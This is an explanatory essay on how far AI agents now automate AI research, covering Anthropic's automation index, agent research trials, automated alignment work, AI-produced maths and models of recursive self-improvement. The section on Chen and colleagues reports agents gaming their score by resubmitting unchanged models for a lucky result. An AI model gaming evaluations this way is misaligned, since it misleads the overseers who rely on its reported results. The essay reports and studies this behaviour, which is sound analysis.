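Anthropic has published a single figure for how much of its research AI does, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude reached AL4 in 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area.

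Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them, so Claude helped to grade its own work. Even if the work stayed the same, the figure could rise because a newer model grades more generously or because staff write more about their agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that the company plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators could check the index by rating a sample of the records themselves.

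Even an accurate index would not measure speed. If its percentages were shares of working time and Claude did its 26% instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole job would go only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into the same limit, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's bottleneck is now the people who review the code.

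Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also provides some evidence about judgement. According to a summary by gentic.news, it compares the next step that people chose during research sessions with the step a model would have taken. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a real improvement in what researchers often call taste, but choosing the next step within a project is a smaller decision than choosing the project.

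### Research with and without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research questions. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model started with. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and time on rented chips. An author of each original paper, or two in one case, then helped grade the result as a conference submission.

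The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled almost all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

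The agents' first ideas were reasonable too, and the reviewers recognised hypotheses like the ones they had started with. But the agents dropped these ideas after small tests that could not show whether they were right. In the work on personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after 5. An automated reviewer accepted none of the drafts in fifteen rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The agents were therefore weakest at testing and selecting ideas, although they also struggled to think of new ones once the first had failed.

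This is a small piece of evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the organisers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The agents also had six days for work that had taken the original authors months. But when the researchers repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way, so the failure was probably not specific to one company's model.

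Some AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepts.

Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including lying under pressure and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score was the geometric mean of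 the improvements on three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by working on only one.

The agents reduced all ten behaviours but did not eliminate them. The improvement carried over to tests the agents had never seen. In two runs on sycophancy, they closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, some of which would have been high by luck. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

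Most of this success came from quickly adapting known methods. In 98% of the proposals for sycophancy, the model learned from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Chen and colleagues then ran two more agents and required an AI judge to approve the novelty of their proposals. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the ratings of the human ideas. In a separate audit, the more novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Developers can therefore push agents towards unusual ideas, but they still need a good test of which ones work.

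Agents may also learn to satisfy the test without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the tasks had clear scores and close monitoring. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that where success is hard to judge, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

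### Mathematics as a test of originality

Open problems in mathematics are a cleaner test of originality, because nobody knows the answer in advance and other people can check the proof, though a correct answer may still not be new. A website collects more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. The mathematician who runs the site replied that the model had found published solutions he had not known about. In January 2026 Terence Tao described a stronger case, in which AI tools had solved an Erdős problem more or less on their own. Nobody had found that result in print, though mathematicians had proved similar ones by similar methods.

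The claims have since become much larger. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about the equations of fluid flow, a proposed proof of a conjecture about quantum computers, hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem behind Littman's graph, and implies that *c* in the running time *c*ⁿ can never fall below some number greater than 1. If a refutation holds up, some algorithms can bring *c* as close to 1 as anyone likes, which would surprise most specialists.

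Mathematicians will need time to check the 722 manuscripts OpenAI published in October 2026. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, OpenAI acknowledges that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If Lean accepts a proof, the logic is almost certainly sound, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the title. A mistake in one definition can turn a deep conjecture into a trivial one. Lean also can't show whether an idea is new or important.

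If even a modest share of these results are correct and new, AI systems can find ideas that mathematicians had missed. This would count against the view that AI can only recombine what people have already written. But most of the ideas would answer questions that people had already asked. Mathematicians can also check a formal proof easily, however hard it was to find, but an AI researcher who proposes a new network design may have to pay for a very large training run to learn whether it works at the largest scale.

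### Harder ideas and limited compute

A faster search may run short of easy ideas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies kept expanding their research. Tom Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard model of this pattern to AI in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Leaving out a constant, the model is

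*g* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

where *g* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *L* is research effort and *A* is the efficiency already reached. If β is 0.5, a fourfold rise in efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is also 0.5, restoring the old growth rate takes four times the effort, since doubling the effort raises growth by only 41%.

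AI could increase *L* enormously. In August 2026, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. But copies of one model may duplicate one another's work more than people do, like the agents that nearly all chose the same approach to sycophancy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes cheaper agents, which do more of the tasks AI can already do, from more capable agents, which reduce the share of tasks only people can do. If research needs both kinds of task, making agents cheaper helps a company less and less while people remain the bottleneck.

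Experiments could be a tighter limit than labour. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a company will use about 20% more compute per researcher when σ is 2, but only about 5% more when σ is 0.5. Suppose that labour *L* and experimental compute *C* both start at 1 and matter equally, so that research output is

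*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

AI then makes labour a hundred times as plentiful, but compute stays the same. The result depends almost entirely on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times as high |
| 1 (as a limit) | 10 times as high |
| 0.5 | Twice as high |
| 0 (as a limit) | Unchanged |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies from data on wages and research compute. Their basic model suggests that labour can readily replace compute. Their alternative model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, puts σ close to 0. A company with ten times as much compute can't run more full-scale experiments if its largest models also take ten times as much compute to train. The data are too limited to choose between the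 models. Cunningham's 2026 paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their findings as inconclusive.

If the best ideas show their full value only at large scale, as the transformer may have done, an agent that tests only small models could discard them. The methods that Chen's agents discovered still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but a new design for the largest models may have to work at thousands of times the scale of the first test. Agents might also save compute by predicting which experiments are worth running. The specially trained version of GPT-4.1 made such predictions better than human experts.

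Compute can also grow. If better AI earns more money, developers can spend it on more chips and run more experiments. This route is slower because it depends on how quickly people can build chip factories, power stations and data centres.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI that speeds up AI research creates a feedback loop, but the loop may be too weak to keep progress accelerating. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that if companies added no more people or compute, AI progress would keep speeding up only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think the figure has been rising.

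A loop below the threshold can still make a large difference. At 9/15, or 60%, of the required strength, each gain leads to another 60% as large, so the total approaches 2.5 times the initial gain.

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By the same arithmetic, the loop would add only 11% to 25% to an initial gain. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham's model, so the two probably differ mainly over the model's inputs. One doubtful input is how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues based their 9% on reported gains among engineers, who may overestimate how much faster they have become. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

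He also argues that progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at about the same rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra as it had since late 2024, even though companies were by then handing far more of their research to agents. No public measure of capability has sped up by close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for agent use might suggest.

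Steady progress doesn't prove that the agents contribute little. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without the agents, and Naam himself suggests that developers may need better AI just to maintain the pace. Research done in August also can't improve a model released in July, so if research did accelerate in the summer of 2026, capability scores might not show it until 2027.

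An acceleration could also be temporary. Agents will probably start by improving whatever is easiest to measure, such as the code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. After that, progress would again depend on work that is harder to test, such as finding new network designs.

The evidence so far shows that AI has made the engineering side of research much faster and has sped up discovery on some problems where a program can score each attempt. Nobody has yet shown publicly that AI systems can find a new idea for AI on the scale of the transformer.

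Some of the ideas experts think are missing could suit this kind of search. A better way to learn from little data, for example, should do well in the BabyLM contest, where agents could try hundreds of designs because the models are small. But a design that wins there might fail at full scale.
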